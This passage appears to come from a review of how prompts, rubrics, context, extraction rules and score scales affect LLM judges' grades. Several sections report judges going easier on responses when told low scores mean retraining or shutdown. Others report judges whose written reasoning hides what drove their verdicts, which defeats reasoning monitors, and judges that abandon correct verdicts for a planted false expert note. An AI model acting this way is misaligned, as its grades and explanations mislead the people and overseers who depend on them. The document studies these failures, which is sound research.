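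The intervals are wide because there are only 27 errors per judge. A part of the prompt with three levels and no effect would still explain about 8% of the variance (2/26) on average by chance. The interval for rubric detail with Gemini is far above 8%, but the intervals for Claude and GPT-5.4 reach 8% or lower. Finding a significant effect for one judge but not for another also doesn't prove that the two effects differ. It is plausible that each judge responds to different parts of the prompt, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the percentages.

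Corsi and colleagues also compared the best and worst results with a very simple baseline, which gives every essay the average mark for its university:

| University | Lowest RMSE | Highest RMSE | RMSE of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.84 (Gemini, full rubric) | 10.94 (Claude, no rubric) | 6.95 |
| B | 9.74 (GPT-5.4, full rubric) | 13.89 (Gemini, full rubric) | 11.44 |
| C | 6.40 (Gemini, no rubric) | 10.19 (Claude, no rubric) | 7.02 |

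A judge with a higher error than the baseline is further from the human marks than someone who gives every essay the same mark without reading it. At every university, the worst combination has a higher error than the baseline and the best does not. The best and worst results at university B both used the full rubric, while the best result at university C used no rubric.

Corsi and colleagues chose these extremes after seeing the results on the same essays. The lowest and highest of many errors are usually partly due to chance, so the gap between them would probably shrink with new essays. The researchers call the gap an upper bound and have kept 611 other essays for a later test. The best and worst results at each university also come from different judges, so the gaps of 3.8 to 5.1 marks include differences between judges as well as prompts.

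### Why a small share of variance can matter

Corsi and colleagues also analysed the individual marks. The prompt explained 2.0% of the variance for Gemini, 1.2% for Claude and 0.4% for GPT-5.4, because most of the variation came from the essays. These effects look too small to matter, yet they can decide whether a judge beats the baseline. The reason is that RMSE has two parts:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = b^2 + s^2$$

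Here $b$ is the judge's average error, which reflects its severity, and $s$ is the standard deviation of its errors around that average.

Suppose that $s$ is 6.5 at university A. With no average error, the judge's RMSE is 6.5, which is better than the baseline of 6.95. A prompt that lowers every mark by three raises the RMSE to $\sqrt{6.5^2 + 3^2}$, or 7.16, which is worse than the baseline. If half of the prompts have this effect and half have none, the prompts add $1.5^2$, or 2.25, to the variance of the marks. If the marks have a standard deviation of about 10, as the human marks did across the three universities, the prompts account for roughly 2% of their variance of about 100.

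RMSE is a kind of average, so lowering every mark by three can raise it by at most three. Corsi and colleagues write that shifts of two or three marks per essay add up across a cohort to the 4–5 point differences in RMSE, but such shifts can explain only part of those differences. The rest must come from larger shifts under particular prompts, changes in $s$ or differences between the judges.

### Rubrics that the human markers also used

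A detailed rubric should help most when the human markers followed it too, which may explain why *Grade Like a Human* (2024) reported opposite results on two sets of short answers. A detailed rubric improved grading on the OS dataset, where the human markers had used that rubric. The Mohler dataset came without marking criteria, so the researchers generated a detailed rubric with their own algorithm. The grades were worse with this rubric than with the standard answer alone.

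The largest improvement from a rubric comes from finance. In *FrontierFinance*, Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build financial models in spreadsheets, such as a forecast for a company buyout. These tasks took human experts 18 hours on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the results, and its scores correlated with human grades at .204 when it used a general scale from 0 to 100 and at .627 when it used a finance professional's detailed rubrics, with up to 140 criteria.

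However, several things changed at once. Someone without financial expertise wrote the general scale, and the judge received the detailed rubric one category at a time. The human graders also used the detailed rubric, so part of the improvement may come from giving the judge the graders' definition of quality. That is useful to a company that wants its own standard applied, but it doesn't show that the judge became better at recognising good financial work in general.

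The sample is also small. The human graders marked outputs from two AI systems on each of ten tasks. With 20 outputs, a 95% interval would run from about −.26 to .59 for the lower correlation and from about .25 to .84 for the higher one.

The rubric also did not correct the judge's leniency. Over all 25 tasks, the judge gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 83.0%, while the human graders gave them 70.9% and 61.8% on the ten tasks they graded.

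Shi and colleagues' main experiment on code has the same overlap between judge and human markers, but it also includes a comparison without that overlap. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each of 48 bugs, engineers corrected the rubrics, and Gemini then judged 115 patches. Its agreement with the human verdicts (kappa) was .57 with the corrected rubrics and .38 with the drafts. The human markers had used the corrected rubrics, which favours those rubrics in this comparison.

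The fairer test compares two kinds of draft rubrics, neither of which the human markers used. The normal drafts followed a template with sections for the cause of the bug, the requirements for a valid fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. When Shi and colleagues removed this template from the instructions for writing the rubric, kappa fell from .38 to .29.

The reported precision and recall imply that the judge accepted about 48 patches with the templated drafts and about 71 without the template, while the human markers accepted 44. Removing the template therefore made the judge more lenient. With only 115 patches, though, each kappa has a standard error of about .09, which is as large as the fall in kappa, so chance could explain the fall.

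### Rubrics that models write or expand

Engineers changed 44 of the 50 rubrics that Gemini drafted for Shi and colleagues, mostly by deleting text. In 31 rubrics they removed unnecessary requirements, such as keeping a patch's changes minimal. In ten they loosened requirements that only the known fix could meet. When the judge used the uncorrected drafts, it rejected about a third of the valid patches.

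Unnecessary detail may also explain why the judges' agreement with people fell by 15–20% in *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, when a language model expanded the criteria. Agreement probably fell because the expansions changed the criteria's meaning and emphasis. Adding concrete examples to the criteria raised agreement by 3–4% when each criterion was marked as either met or not met. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), a study of essay scoring and instruction following, also found that examples with context raised agreement and that more complex criteria tended to lower it.

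A poor rubric can make a model grade less accurately than it would with no rubric. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites an experiment in which simple machine-written rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of how well models judge answers, from 55.6% to 42.9%. More detailed rubrics don't always help newer models. In *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), four models turned rubrics of different lengths into grading prompts for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. GPT-5.4 wrote the best prompt for the specificity criterion, using the shortest rubric.

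A more selective approach is to have models rewrite only the parts of a rubric on which judges disagree. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They divided the rubrics for three datasets into 75 clauses. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote 23 of the clauses that had caused the most disagreement and, as a control, 23 chosen at random from the rest.

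On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, the judges' agreement with one another rose from .577 to .646 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. The random edits left it at about .572, so the gain depended on which clauses Claude rewrote. But agreement with the experts did not improve. The rank correlation changed by −.007, with an interval from −.037 to .021. On the other two datasets, which cover health conversations and chat, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance.

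An unclear rubric clause can be read in several ways. Rewriting it can lead all the judges to the same reading, but that may not be the one the experts intended. More agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that a rubric has improved, unless someone also checks their verdicts against human marks.

### Predicting the verdict without the answer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, the study of HealthBench that also reversed the meaning of criteria, tested whether a judge's verdicts depend on the answers it is judging. If they do, the criterion alone should not reveal the verdict. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged answers that four language models gave to health questions. The researchers then trained a text classifier to predict its verdicts from only the criteria.

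The classifier's balanced accuracy was between .80 and .88, depending on which model had written the answers. Balanced accuracy averages the classifier's accuracy on criteria the judge marked as met and its accuracy on those marked as not met, so guessing gives .50. Ordinary accuracy looks less impressive because one verdict was much more common than the other. For answers by Google's Gemma, the classifier was right 82.6% of the time, but always guessing the more common verdict would have been right 89.4% of the time.

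Criteria of unequal difficulty could produce this result even if the judge made no mistakes. Suppose that half of the criteria are easy, such as advising the patient to see a doctor, and 90% of answers meet them, while the other half are hard, such as naming the correct starting dose of a drug, and 10% of answers meet them. A classifier given only the criteria could then predict the judge's verdicts with a balanced accuracy of .90 by choosing "met" for every easy criterion and "not met" for every hard one. Criteria that describe a rare fault, such as a repetitive answer, would also be predictable, because most answers don't have the fault.

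The researchers accept that difficulty could explain the association, but argue that features of the dataset are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the classifier never sees an answer and the effect also appears with criteria from *ResearchRubrics*. Neither point rules out difficulty, which a classifier can often estimate from a criterion's wording in any dataset. A better test would train the same classifier on physicians' verdicts. If it predicted those equally well, the judge would not be adding to the association. If a criterion's wording predicted the judge's verdict even among cases where the physicians' verdicts were the same, that would be evidence of a fault in the judge.

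Another experiment in the study keeps the criterion fixed, so differences in difficulty between criteria can't affect the result. The model Mistral-7B wrote one answer to meet the criterion and one to violate it, and Qwen judged both. Across 493 pairs, Qwen got both verdicts right 37.7% of the time, got both wrong 17.8% of the time, and gave both answers the same verdict in the remaining 44.4%. A judge that tossed a coin for each answer would average 25%, 25% and 50%. Some of Qwen's apparent errors may have occurred because Mistral didn't write the answer it was asked for, although the researchers inspected the pairs by hand.

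When the researchers reversed the criteria, most of the verdicts that stayed the same were "not met". In grading Gemma's answers, Qwen marked both the original criterion and its opposite as not met in 82.4% of cases, and both as met in only 0.8%. An answer can fail both versions, but the imbalance would also arise if Qwen tended to answer "not met" regardless of the criterion.

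## Experiments on consequences, prior verdicts and other context in the prompt

A grading prompt often includes context beyond the instruction and rubric, such as the author's name, an earlier grader's score or the consequences of failing. This context can frame an answer as better or worse than it is. To test for framing effects, researchers add the context to the prompt and keep the answer the same. If the context has no bearing on the answer's quality, the grade should not change.

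### What happens after a low score

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when they are told what a grade will lead to. They collected 1,520 responses to prompts from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and a general quality benchmark, MT-Bench. The responses included good answers, refusals, openly harmful answers and borderline answers, which were subtly harmful or misleading.

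The open models Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rated every response as safe or unsafe four times, once without context and once with each of three consequences. The consequences were that models with low scores would be retrained, that models with low scores would be shut down, and that models with high scores would be released to millions of users. This produced 18,240 judgements.

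The largest shift that Gupta and colleagues highlight came from DeepSeek-R1, which rated 33.1% of HarmBench's borderline responses unsafe without context and 23.3% when the prompt said high scores would lead to release. The researchers had expected that consequence to make judges stricter. Most shifts were much smaller. The paper's summary reports average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across the two safety benchmarks, but its full results average to a fall of 2.7 points on HarmBench and 0.5 on WildGuard.

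Greater leniency can also be correct. Qwen rated 10.0% of the good HarmBench responses unsafe without context and 7.3% with each of the consequences. This drop presumably means fewer false alarms.

### Did the consequences cause the shift?

The baseline prompt had one generic sentence, and the other three added both a description of the evaluation (as a safety audit, for example) and a consequence. The judges may have reacted to the consequence, to the mention of a safety evaluation or to the longer prompt. Verdicts moved in the same direction whether the consequence was a penalty for low scores or a reward for high ones, which suggests that the specific consequence may not have mattered much. The experiment had no control prompt with a neutral addition of the same length, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

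Gupta and colleagues also did not rerun the same prompts, so it is unknown how often the judges would change their verdicts without any change to the prompt. Yorke warns that the 21.2% rerun rate on Arena-Hard comes from pairwise comparisons and may not apply to judges that classify answers. If 10% to 20% of verdicts on 150 responses changed at random, the share rated unsafe would typically move by 2.6 to 3.7 points. Many of the shifts that Gupta and colleagues report are no larger than that.

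Some of the larger differences are unlikely to be due to chance, though. Qwen rated nine fewer of the 150 borderline HarmBench responses as unsafe when the prompt mentioned retraining. The reported p-value, below .01, is possible only if at most one verdict changed from safe to unsafe.

The case for a general leniency effect rests on a count across 72 cells of results from the two safety benchmarks, one for each combination of judge, benchmark, type of response and consequence. Gupta and colleagues report that 58 cells had a shift of zero or below, and that the chance of getting at least 58 heads in 72 coin tosses is less than one in a thousand.

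The full tables contain 56 such cells. The judge became more lenient in 46, and nothing changed in the other ten. Six of those ten are Qwen's ratings of refusals. Qwen rated none of the refusals unsafe at baseline, so it could not have become more lenient, yet these cells count as evidence of leniency. Without the ten unchanged cells, the judge became more lenient in 46 out of 62.

The cells are also not independent, because all three consequences share one baseline run. If a judge happened to be strict in that run, it would look more lenient in all three comparisons. Averaging over the consequences leaves 24 comparisons, with the judge more lenient in 17, stricter in five and unchanged in two. If the added text had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, and even that figure assumes that judges who rated the same responses are independent. The split is 11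 to 0 on HarmBench but only 6 to 5 on WildGuard, so the evidence that the added text made these judges more lenient is fairly good for HarmBench and weak for WildGuard.

The count leaves out MT-Bench, where the results were mixed. The share of flawed answers that DeepSeek-V3 rated unsafe fell by 12.5 points in the release condition, more than in the headline result. But the share of refusals it rated unsafe rose with every consequence tested, by 3.8 to 11.3 points.

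### What the judge's reasoning leaves out

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of these reasoning texts for words about the consequences and found none. They conclude that monitoring the reasoning does not reveal the bias.

The search found no matches for a list of keywords, but that list includes ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production". Thousands of discussions of harmful requests would probably contain at least one of these, so the search may not have worked properly. Even if it did, the lack of matches does not show that the judge concealed its reasons. Most verdicts did not change, so in those cases there was no influence to mention, and a judge that reacted to the length of the prompt would have no reason to discuss retraining.

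Other experiments give better evidence that explanations are a poor guide to what influenced a verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judges choose between two texts with invented labels for date or author, then swapped the labels. Swapping "old" and "new" on two pieces of creative writing produced a 71-point change in how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first, and its explanations never mentioned the date. On factual questions, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57%, but the swap still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points, respectively. Some of that shift may be reasonable, because an old answer to a factual question can be out of date.

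Labels describing an answer's author also affect a model's judgments. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labeled "expert" and the second was labeled "unknown", and 44% when the labels were swapped. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of language models in education, reports that ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, gave identical writing different scores depending on the race, social class and school in the student's profile.

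### An earlier grader's verdict

Harnesses often keep earlier scores in the judge's prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note describing the text as a revision and giving a previous score. The previous scores were random numbers below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell the most, by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

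This does not show that the judges moved towards the number they saw, because the note also included an attempt number and the researchers tested neither an irrelevant number nor a high previous score. In a closer test on one story, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and changing the previous score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. The judge may have treated the note as a sign that the work had already failed. On a summary, however, higher previous scores led to somewhat higher new ones.

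Other students' reports and grades can also affect a student's grade. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had Grok 4.1 Fast grade 50 reports from a software engineering course, both separately and in one conversation that kept all the earlier reports and grades. The intraclass correlation between separate and sequential grades was .37 for one order of students and .51 for the reverse. Repeated separate runs on a set of 180 reports had correlations of at least .67. The history therefore changed the ranking more than the model's usual inconsistency would.

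Judges that can check the facts still sometimes give in to a false verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could run code, query databases or search the web before deciding whether an AI agent had completed a task. The judges then saw a note in which a supposed expert had reached the opposite verdict. The false note reversed 38% of Claude Opus 4.7's originally correct verdicts, 28% of GPT-OSS-120B's, 24% of Qwen3-235B's and 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

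Some of these verdicts would have changed on a rerun anyway, and Brown and colleagues do not subtract that share. But they also tested a hesitant note from someone who claimed no expertise. Averaged over judges and datasets, the hesitant note reversed 11% of correct verdicts, and the confident note reversed 31%. Inconsistency between runs affects both figures, so it can't explain the 20-point difference.

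The effect also depends on whether the note asserts a fault or asks the judge to look for one. Brown and colleagues gave failed attempts to Sonnet 4.6, along with a list of possible error types. When the note asserted that the errors were present, the judge marked 46% to 65% of the types it had previously left unmarked. When the note asked it to check for them, it marked 22% to 24%. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as filler text of equal length. Gupta and colleagues had no control of this kind. Brown and colleagues had no answer key for the error types, so some of the additional marks may have been correct.

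The judges' reasoning often referred openly to the note. One judge confirmed that an agent had correctly moved all 200 records in a database, then failed the work because the expert had failed it. In about 70% of the two Claude judges' wrongful reversals, the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the expert, according to a panel of three models that included Opus 4.7 itself.

Telling Sonnet to disregard earlier verdicts reduced its wrongful reversals from 18% to 5%. But when notes contradicted a wrong verdict, the same instruction reduced the share of mistakes Sonnet corrected from 30% to 12%.

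### Records with gaps

Some context should affect the verdict, such as a register of which regulations are still in force, but a judge may rely on the register even where it is incomplete. Shah, Kakade and Patel studied this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), using 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The judges were given the title, date and abstract of each old standard and its replacement, and checked answers that cited the old one. Shah and colleagues then added a record of replacements with half the entries removed, so that it wrongly listed 24 of the old standards as in force.

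| Judge | Errors caught from the texts alone | With the incomplete record | With the record labelled as unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 | 2 |

All four judges again caught fewer errors when Shah and colleagues removed a different random half of the entries, although 12 of the 24 removed entries were the same as before. The judges also caught far fewer errors than with text only when the record stated just that it listed no replacement, which was true.

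The judges had some reason to trust the record. With a complete record, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. They also raised fewer false alarms about older standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. Labelling the record as unverified brought most of those false alarms back. GPT-5.5, for example, wrongly flagged eight of 48 such standards when given only the texts, none when also given the incomplete record, and ten when that record was labelled unverified.

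The reply format also affected what the judges reported. When Shah and colleagues added an option to report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 gaps, while the other judges rarely or never used it.

### Emotional stories

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) found that emotional stories in the prompt had almost no effect on models' decisions. Eight models decided loan applications, emergency triage cases and academic appeals under explicit rules. In one case, the rules required a credit score of 680 and the applicant had 672. The prompt also contained either an emotional story, such as an account of hardship, or a neutral text of about the same length. The emotional story changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.4.

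The models did respond to relevant facts. When Chun and Elkins changed a fact that should have reversed the decision, such as raising the credit score to 700, 82.2% of decisions were correct. But only 44% and 55% were correct for two of the three academic appeals, so the stories' lack of effect is less informative there.

The main prompt told the models to ignore the story. Without that instruction, the shift was +1.0 points. The shift was +2.4 points, with an interval from −1.1 to +5.8, when the prompt also omitted the rules against personal stories and placed the story among the facts. That interval extends beyond the three points that Chun and Elkins treat as negligible. An extension to immigration cases found a small but detectable shift of +0.8.

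DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the story whenever there was one and rejected it as irrelevant. A judge can therefore mention context without being influenced by it. Claude 3 Haiku did the opposite and was influenced by dates it never mentioned.

Across these studies, judges changed their assessments when the prompt made a claim about the answer, whether through an earlier verdict, a label for the date or author, or a record of whether a source was current. Emotional stories had little effect. But the tasks also differed, and grading an essay leaves more room for judgement than checking whether a credit score of 672 is below 680. When Chun and Elkins tried an academic case that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", the shift was +8.2 points, although the interval from −1.5 to +17.9 includes zero. A hardship story might therefore affect an essay mark more than a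 loan decision.

### The same framing in different subjects

If framing affects some subjects more than others, it can create a gap between their grades even when every prompt contains the same context. Three studies allow a comparison of framing effects across subjects. In one of them, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics, under ten descriptions of who wrote them.

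| Study | Added context | Effect by type of material |
|---|---|---|
| Kapetanovic and colleagues | low previous score | on a scale of 0 to 5: code review −0.05, creative writing −0.28, summaries −0.32, factual answers −0.34 |
| Germani and Spitale, DeepSeek Reasoner only | author described as a person from China | agreement: all topics −6.2%, international relations −24.4%, war in Gaza +1.2% |
| Chun and Elkins | emotional story | favourable decisions, in percentage points: academic appeals −0.5, lending +0.3, triage −0.8 |

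Kapetanovic and colleagues come closest to showing a judge-by-subject interaction in grading. The same kind of note lowered scores for creative writing by about 0.24 points more than it lowered scores for code review (interval 0.07 to 0.37). They used only five texts of each type, so the difference may not hold for other texts. Germani and Spitale found even more variation by topic, but they measured agreement with an opinion rather than the quality of an answer.

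None of these studies tests the same framing on student work in several school or university subjects, so there is no direct evidence on whether, for example, including a previous grade in the prompt would affect a history mark more than a physics mark.

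## Audits of score scales, output formats and answer extraction

Benchmark reports usually name the model, the questions and any judge. They often omit how the harness found the answer in the model's reply, what it did when it found none, how long the reply could be and what scale the judge used. Researchers can test the first two choices without running a model again by scoring the same saved replies under different rules. Any difference in the scores then comes from the harness.

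### Finding the answer in the text

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) compares three ways of extracting final answers from Qwen3-8B's solutions to 1,319 school mathematics problems. Taking the last number in each solution gave an accuracy of 90.37%. Taking the number after the marker "####" gave 87.87%, because some solutions stated their final value elsewhere. A looser rule gave 54.59%. It searched for phrases such as "answer is" and for equals signs, and sometimes picked a number from the middle of the working.

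The extraction rule also matters for reasoning models on multiple-choice questions, because they often discuss the options before choosing one. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) audited the scoring code of eight benchmarks that combine text with images. One of them, MMAD, has questions about images of industrial parts, such as whether a part is defective, with the options "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". Of MMAD's 13 scoring scripts, 11 take the last option letter in a reply as the answer and 2 take the first.

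Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking tends to repeat the list of options in its reasoning, so the first answer letter in a reply often comes from that list. The same replies scored 78.4% when the last letter was taken as the answer and 68.9% when the first was, a difference of 9.5 points (interval 6.4 to 13.1). Taking the last letter is clearly better here, since it matched the model's stated answer in all 1,666 replies checked. The model scored lower than its non-reasoning sibling (83.7%) under either rule.

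A different extraction rule changed a ranking on ScienceQA, a benchmark of school science questions. The benchmark's released script accepts only "The answer is X.", but the models mostly wrote "The answer is (X)." When Hasan and Lwowski accepted both forms, Llama-3.2-11B's score rose from 44.8% to 74.3%, which moved it from last to fourth among five models.

### When the harness finds no answer

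Asked whether a part was defective, one model replied, "The object is a nail." The benchmarks that Hasan and Lwowski audited have different fallback rules for replies like this:

| Fallback rule | Used by | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the option whose spelling is closest to the reply | MMAD | "Yes", which happened to be correct |
| Choose an option at random | MMMU, ScienceQA | correct half the time with two options |
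| Record a fixed answer | POPE | always "yes" |
| Give no credit | MathVision | always wrong |

On MMAD, Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% with the closest-option rule and 52.2% when unreadable replies got no credit. Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% and 44.4% under the same two rules. The other three models always gave a clear letter, so their scores did not change. Across the benchmarks, changing only the fallback rule did not reliably change the models' ranking, even where it changed their scores by more than 20 points.

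Hasan and Lwowski also had people review 110 of the unreadable MMAD replies without seeing the correct answers. The models had chosen an option in 23% of them, but the closest-option rule marked 72% correct. Giving no credit was also wrong for the 17% of replies that stated the correct answer in words. Hasan and Lwowski conclude that no rule is reliable, although giving no credit was much closer to the human reading on these replies.

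The same rules apply to a refusal if the harness treats it as an unreadable reply. With four options and a random fallback, a model that refused every question would score about 25%. Retries do not remove the problem. VLMEvalKit, a widely used harness, still picks an option at random if several attempts to extract an answer fail. A better extraction step can help more. MathVista uses a language model to extract the answer before applying the closest-option rule, which reduced the rule's effect from about 10 points to 0.9.

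### Replies that run out of room

A harness also limits the length of a reply, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Verma's test on the same mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. The 256-token limit cut off 59.2% of the solutions.

A short token limit can also distort comparisons between models. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B scored 8.4% at 256 tokens because it used all of them on reasoning before reaching an answer. At that limit, a model that reasons at length would rank below a weaker model that answers immediately.

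A tight output limit can prevent a model acting as a judge from returning a valid verdict. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked models to check answers in four subjects and allowed eight tokens for the verdict. The Qwen3 models and several small models based on DeepSeek-R1 returned no valid verdicts under this limit.

### Two MMLU scores for one model

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. Verma gave Qwen3-14B the same 1,000 questions in four ways:

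| How the harness got the answer | Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted a letter from the written reply | chat format, no examples | 77.20% |
| Extracted a letter from the written reply | chat format, five examples | 75.20% |
| Compared the probabilities of the options | plain text, five examples | 75.80% |
| Compared the probabilities of the letters at the start of the reply | chat format | 21.10% |

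The last score is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The cause is a mismatch between the prompt and the place where the harness looked for the answer:

1. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. A harness can use these probabilities to choose an answer without asking the model to write one.
2. In a plain-text prompt with examples, each example question ends with its answer. The model therefore expects an answer to follow the final question, and the probabilities at that point reflect its choice.
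3. A chat format adds markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The reply may start with an ordinary word or some reasoning, with the letter coming later.
4. The harness still compares A, B, C and D at the first position. If the model was about to write something else, all four letters may have very low probabilities, and the highest of them says little about which answer the model would have given.

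The gap between the written answers and the letter probabilities varied by model, from 1.6 points for Mistral-7B to 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 56 for Qwen3-14B. A gap as large as Qwen3-14B's could reverse a ranking. Elsewhere Verma reports an MMLU score of 51.0% for Mistral-7B, about 26 points below Qwen3-14B's best score but about 30 points above its worst.

Verma also found that rearranging the same five examples changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions from 35.8% to 69.8%.

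### Numerical scales

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 numerical scales and converted the scores to a range of 0 to 100. On Arena-Hard, the average converted score was 97.4 with a scale of 0 to 5, 93.3 with 0 to 100 and 89.9 with 0.74 to 1.48. Across all benchmarks in the main test, 14.2% of individual scores differed by more than ten points from the same answer's score on the 0-to-5 scale.

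Part of the explanation is that the judge gives some scores more often than others. On a scale of 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% of answers a 7.0, perhaps because 7 is a round number. A 7.0 then converts to (7.0 − 6.2)/(7.2 − 6.2), or 80 out of 100. On the 0-to-5 scale, the judge gave 78.9% of answers the maximum.

Scores on the 6.2-to-7.2 scale came closer to those on the 0-to-5 scale when the judge was told to give the stated maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the share of scores that differed by more than ten points between the two scales fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, probably because deciding whether a chat reply is "excellent" is harder than deciding whether a solution is correct.

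In the main test by Kim and colleagues, the six benchmarks kept the same order on all 13 scales, but the gaps between them changed. On the 0-to-5 scale, answers to MATH-500 scored 9.0 points higher than answers to GPQA, a test of biology, physics and chemistry. On the 0-to-1 scale, the gap was 12.6 points. The answers and the judge were the same, so the scale affected the two subjects differently. Kim and colleagues did not test whether a different scale changes the ranking of competing systems.

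Kim and colleagues also conclude that tasks requiring more judgement are more sensitive to the scale. On average, 19.9% of scores changed by more than ten points on these tasks, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. But the figure was lower for Arena-Hard, which requires judgement (9.9%), than for AIME, a mathematics competition with definite answers (14.6%).

The choice of judge mattered more. Changing from the 0-to-5 scale to the 0.74-to-1.48 scale moved 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores and 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's scores by more than ten points.

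### The order and labels of score levels

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed how the prompt presented five-point rubrics but kept their content the same. They listed the levels from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. Depending on the change and the dataset, GPT-4o gave a different score to 16% to 28% of answers, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B to 28% to 46%. Li and colleagues did not subtract any score changes that would have occurred from rerunning the same prompt.

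The judges' rankings of the answers agreed with human scores about as well as before. On the two datasets with human scores, the Spearman correlation changed by no more than about .03 in 38 of 40 comparisons. Most judges' overall score distributions also changed little. So these changes mainly affected individual marks, which matter more to a student than to someone comparing averages.

Li and colleagues then added a reference answer with a score attached. When that score was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges tended to give the answer they were marking a similar score. Adding a full-mark reference changed about 46% of GPT-4o's scores, more than any change to the order or labels did, but the new scores correlated better with the human scores.

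### Two, three or five labels

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B grade students' short answers to science questions. The model matched the human label 76% of the time when it chose between two labels, correct and incorrect. With five labels, which include "partially correct", "contradictory" and "irrelevant", the match rate was 57%. With three labels, it was between those two figures.

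Some of this fall is expected, because more labels leave more ways to disagree. The reported figures imply that chance agreement fell from about 51% to 35%. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, also fell, from .51 to .34. The judge was lenient with partial credit, often labelling irrelevant answers partially correct. The study does not show whether the number of labels affects rankings, since it used one judge and the five labels are categories with no clear order.

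Deng and colleagues also ran the judge ten times on each answer and passed the answer to a human if too few runs agreed. When at least six runs had to agree, 41% of the five-label grades were wrong. When all ten had to agree, 36% were still wrong, and humans had to mark 46% of the answers.

### Replacing and combining judges

Instead of running the same judge again, one can use a different judge or several at once. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested both in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. Replacing Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-4B raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a difficult set of paired answers. Replacing one MiniMax model with the next release made no detectable difference on any of the four datasets.

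A different judge ranked first on each of the three datasets that used paired answers. Yang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the judges' verdicts but did not test whether using a different judge would change the ranking of the systems being judged.

Combining judges into a jury works best when they make different mistakes. If each of three judges is right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$. For $p = 0.7$, this is 78.4%. Yang and colleagues account for shared errors by letting the probability of a correct vote, $q$, vary from question to question:

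$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the judges' errors. When $\rho$ is high, $q$ is usually close to 0 or 1, so the judges tend to be right or wrong together on a given question. With $p$ and $\rho$ both 0.7, a majority of three is right only 70.4% of the time, compared with 70% for one judge.

Yang and colleagues sampled several votes from the same model on LLMBar and found correlations between the votes of about .66 to .71 for a MiniMax model and .94 to .97 for the Qwen3 models. Increasing the jury from one vote to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

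Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their models had made independent errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a finding that nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

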